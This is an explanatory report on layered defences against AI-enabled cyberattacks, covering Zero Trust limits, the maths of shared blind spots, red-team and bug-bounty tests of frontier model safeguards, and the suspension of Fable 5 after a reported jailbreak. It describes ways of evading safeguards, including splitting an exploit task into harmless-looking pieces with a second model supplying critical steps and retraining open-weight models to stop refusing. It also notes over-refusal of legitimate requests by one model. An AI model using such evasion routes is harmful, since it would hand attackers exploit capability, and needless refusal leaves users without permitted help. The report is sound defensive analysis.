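Some older systems cannot communicate with an enforcement point. A company can put a group of them behind one shared gateway, but the gateway may not be able to protect each system individually. Suppose 40 of the 200 applications are behind such a gateway, and the employee needs one of those 40. A thief with that employee's login could reach up to 54 applications: the 14 others the employee uses, plus all 40 behind the gateway.

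The problem is worst in operational technology, the equipment that runs factories, power stations and building systems. The consultancy Booz Allen says that these devices often stay in use for 15 to 30 years or more, and that many cannot run login software or accept updates without risk to operations. In its survey of more than 100 federal technology and security leaders, 56% named such systems as a barrier to Zero Trust. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that several US government departments and agencies have published a joint guide on adapting Zero Trust to this equipment, where safety requirements also limit what engineers can change. For example, an extra login might be dangerous on a machine that an operator has to stop immediately.

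Rose and colleagues accept that Zero Trust principles also do not directly apply to public websites, because a company cannot inspect every visitor's device or require every visitor to log in. Those sites have to rely mainly on firewalls and attack scores.

Broad permissions are the most obvious weakness and perhaps the hardest to remove. People change jobs and keep their old access, or a manager approves a whole role because checking each application would take too long. A thief with a stolen login can then pass every check, even though the checks work as intended. Rose and colleagues advise giving privileges to each person individually, not just because the person fits a role. The company in the example could split the administrator's 120 applications among four accounts with 30 each. A thief who stole one login could then reach only 30 applications, unless the administrator kept all four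 passwords in the same place.

Software accounts need the same treatment, including those of AI agents that connect through an approved tool portal. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an automated agent might need only an API key where a person would need two login factors, and that an attacker might trick the agent into doing something the attacker isn't allowed to do. An agent that helps manage access rules is especially risky because a single successful trick could change who has access to all the other systems. Companies can reduce this risk by having a person approve the rule changes an agent proposes.

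## What tests and incidents show about the layers together

A provider might protect a cyber-capable model with three layers: the model's own refusals, a classifier, and account monitoring. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts are of a kind that all three layers miss. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, so testing the layers one at a time would give the same results as before. But about 5% of attempts now get through all three, fifty times as many. Nearly all of these are of the kind that every layer misses, because the three layers together miss only about 1 in 7,000 of the other attempts.

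| Chance of success | Layers fail independently | All three miss the same 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1% | about 5% |
| At least one of 20 attempts | 2% | 64% |
| At least one of 1,000 attempts | 63% | almost 100% |

A fourth layer that also missed 10% would cut the 0.1% to 0.01%. If it had the same blind spot as the other three, about 5% of attempts would still get through.

The table treats attempts as independent, but an attacker who finds the blind spot will keep using it. Banning an account after 20 attempts works well in the case shown in the first column but badly in the second.

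A single decision can also remove several layers at once, as when OpenAI switched off its classifiers for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates is therefore a poor way to judge a layered defence. Test attacks on the whole system provide better evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have run some.

### Tests of Fable 5's safeguards

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker failed to complete a task with Fable 5, the safeguards were probably the reason, since the model was capable of the work.

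When nobody tried to evade the safeguards, they blocked every offensive task, according to SC Media. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. A block that late still stops most long jobs, but an attacker keeps whatever the model produced before it.

In the main automated test, the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. It had up to 400 turns per task and could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5.4% of the tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8 and about 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards.

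Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple, some involving only encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not seen a success on more complex ones. This makes the 5.4% less alarming, but also a poor estimate for longer or harder work. An attacker more capable than Opus 4.7 might also do better.

People attacked the safeguards too, some on Fable 5 itself and others on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

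| Testers | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |
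| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier approach | One Firefox exploit; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with harmful single questions |

The 1,000 hours were a weaker test than they sound, because participants in the bounty had no direct API access and so could not run highly automated attacks. Unlike Anthropic's own attacker, they also could not go back a step after a block. The bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, so the bounty did not test exactly what Fable 5's users would face.

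The private bounty did use Fable 5. If each of its 2,000 submissions was an independent attempt, no successes is still compatible with a success rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, someone making 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

The AI Security Institute got further in about two days than the bounty hunters did in 1,000 hours, which suggests that expertise matters more than time. Its jailbreak sometimes let Fable 5 carry out several steps of an attack with tools, but the institute could not reliably get the model to finish a long task. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. It warned against treating the two days as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it spent part of that time adapting its methods to long agent tasks.

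Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. A few days of testing can check whether they hold that long, but can't rule out a universal jailbreak that takes a good team two months to find.

### Newer Claude models

In September, Anthropic reran its automated attack with revised tasks and eight runs per model, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

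The most informative test was by Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and judged one to be permitted work. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 had mostly given help that looks defensive or educational taken piece by piece, without being shown the target or the overall aim. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

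Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done as well unaided. Running the second model alone on the same tasks would show whether this is right. If the prediction is wrong, the four cases are a good example of a gap that all the layers share. Refusals, probes, classifiers and account monitoring apply only to traffic that reaches Anthropic, so they miss what a customer does next with another company's model. A fifth layer applied to the same traffic would miss it too.

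The September results are also hard to compare with June's because the rules changed in between. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, so some behaviour that would have counted as a break in June no longer does. Anthropic has said that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, even though they block much less.

Independent results are less favourable. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that automated attacks across ten categories of harm succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, and only one of the categories was cybersecurity, so the higher rate is weak evidence that the cyber safeguards got worse.

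### OpenAI's tests of Astra

Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of the model's training with every other safeguard switched off. OpenAI has since reported that two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refused 79.8% and 87.5% of the same prompts. It cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

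The comparison makes the new models look somewhat better than they are, because the prompts target earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra did not simply memorise them. Cyber was still its weakest category, while it refused 94.7% to 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in this test. Classifiers also limited the help its users could get with biology, but the model had one fewer working layer against that kind of attack than a list of its safeguards would suggest.

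OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that read its answers and adapted their approach, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. This is a much better measure for layered defences, since a real attacker needs only one success. Astra did better than earlier models, but this test also left out the classifiers.

OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together in three ways. Previously reported jailbreaks did not produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, and systematic variations on known attacks also failed. Searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

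One part of this automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate covers only the computing used by the model under attack, so the full effort was larger. The attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. The amount of computing and this extra access suggest a serious search. But the total measures OpenAI's effort, and it would be more useful to know how many GPU-hours it took to find each new jailbreak. Few criminals could afford to look for one if it took 50,000 GPU-hours, but many could if it took 500.

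Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards, with feedback on which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block while leaving the model good enough at exploit work to be useful. This definition is sensible because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that leaves the model confused. But it excludes smaller breaks, and OpenAI does not say how many of those the companies reported.

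### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The next claim came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

Amazon called US government officials on Thursday evening about its researchers' report that Fable 5 had found several flaws and written an exploit for one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

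Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter putting both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

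Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the results in Amazon's report. Over the next two weeks, it worked with the government and Amazon on the retrained classifier. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

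Anthropic says that testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension followed from one finding and a disagreement about how much it mattered, not from a judgment that the layers were weak in general.

The episode tested little besides the classifier, so it does not show whether account monitoring would have caught a criminal who used the same technique against hundreds of targets. It became known only because the people who found the technique reported it. A criminal would not have reported it, so a short list of known incidents is weak evidence that few have happened.

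Withdrawing a model is a last layer of defence, and here it took about a day from Amazon's call. But it has a serious drawback, because the same order also cut off the defenders in Project Glasswing who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

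| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
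| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

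Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule for setting a blocking threshold also measures harm against the available alternatives.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. That makes the capability gain zero, so the other three axes do not matter. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a critic of the restrictions, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

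The government, by contrast, apparently worried about what else the technique might get out of a Mythos-class model, and saw the report's handful of flaws as only a sample. A source familiar with its thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, it does not matter that weaker models produced matching results.

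The two sides disagreed about the scale's first two axes. Anthropic rated what the researchers had obtained, while officials worried about what the same method could obtain. Anthropic's comparison answers the first question fairly convincingly. It is weaker evidence on the second, because reproducing a few results on other models does not show how much further the technique would have gone on Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. Trying it on harder tasks that weaker models cannot do, such as long exploit chains, would test this claim directly.

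The scale would not have settled the argument, but with it both sides would have known which experiment to run. It might also have usefully slowed things down, because such an experiment takes more than 90 minutes. Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can run such tests before a release.

Anthropic wrote the first version of the draft and would rate jailbreaks of its own products, which gives it a reason to score them low. An outside body would be a better judge. Another weakness is that the discoverability axis gives credit for secrecy, although someone else may find the same technique independently.

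A company can also choose which level to report. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3, which would still be serious on this scale. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. If the two companies adopt the same one, readers could at least compare their claims, which they cannot do now because each company uses its own definition of which jailbreaks count.

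### Tests of the layers around a target

There is much less public evidence about the layers that an organisation puts around its own systems. Cloudflare says it confirms that its architecture works by continuously testing how it behaves when parts fail. At the edge of its network, staff attack the firewall by hand and with frontier models. They focus on newly launched products, recently changed systems and the paths an attacker would probably try first. When an attack gets through, they write a rule, release it and test again. Other testers start inside the network.

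This is good practice, but Cloudflare gives no success rates, so an outsider cannot tell how often its testers get through or whether that rate is falling as AI models improve. A company that finds and closes gaps every week might have excellent defences, or it might have a great many gaps.

The most useful figure would be what share of the attacks that get past the firewall then fail at the next layer. Tests that start inside the network can only partly measure this, because the testers choose where to start. Suppose the firewall stops 99% of attackers, and the inner checks stop 95% of the intruders that testers simulate. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate that 0.05% of attackers get through both. But attackers who get past the firewall are probably more skilled than average. If the inner checks stop only half of them, the true figure is 0.5%, ten times the estimate.

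Cloudflare's layers may also share weaknesses, since nearly all of them are its own products and draw on data from across its network. An attack on one customer can therefore improve the defences of all the others, but a fault in something the layers share could weaken several of them at once. Buying the firewall from one company and access control from another avoids some of that risk, though the customer then has to make the two work together.

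The AI Security Institute's earlier tests on simulated networks do not show how the layers work together, because the model started inside the network, past any firewall or attack scoring. A test of both layers together would start an AI attacker outside the network with attack scoring and access rules switched on, then switch off each layer in turn.

### Models that no provider controls

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it outside all of the provider's safeguards, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The attacking models in Franco's study were open-weight models modified in this way.

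How much this undermines the safeguards depends on how far open-weight models lag behind in cyber skills. According to Anthropic's response to Amazon, Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models, identified the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same exploit demonstration. For work of that difficulty, then, open-weight models did not lag behind in June.

The lag may have been large for harder work. Opus 4.8 also matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, but it was far behind Fable 5's underlying model on serious exploits when Anthropic tested both without Fable 5's safeguards.

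| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Building a full exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox | 8.8% | 88.4% |

The two models scored similarly at reproducing flaws, but their scores at exploiting them differed by a factor of ten. Kimi K2.7's result could therefore mean anything from near parity to a very wide gap in exploit writing. It sets a minimum for what open-weight models can do, but it can't be converted into a gap in months. Running the best open-weight models on the same exploit tests would measure the gap in exploit writing directly.

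Such gaps can close quickly. By September, Opus 5 built full exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox trials, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98.0%. In early June, according to SC Media, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, a period that begins this month. The prediction covers both closed and open models, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the threat sound urgent because it was about to release Fable 5. Australia's ASD has pointed out that attackers can also make up part of the gap with a good harness.

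As open-weight models improve, jailbreaks of Fable or Astra will get lower severity ratings even if the safeguards stay the same, because a jailbreak that unlocks only what anyone can already download gives attackers no capability gain. A fall in the number of severe jailbreaks could therefore mean that the safeguards have improved, or just that attackers no longer need to break them.

Safeguards on the best models are still worth having because they give defenders time. If open-weight models are nine months behind, defenders with access to a restricted model have roughly nine months to find and fix the flaws that only such a model can find. This helps a browser maker that releases fixes every few weeks, but it does very little for a factory controller that nobody can update for ten years and that has to rely on the network around it for protection.
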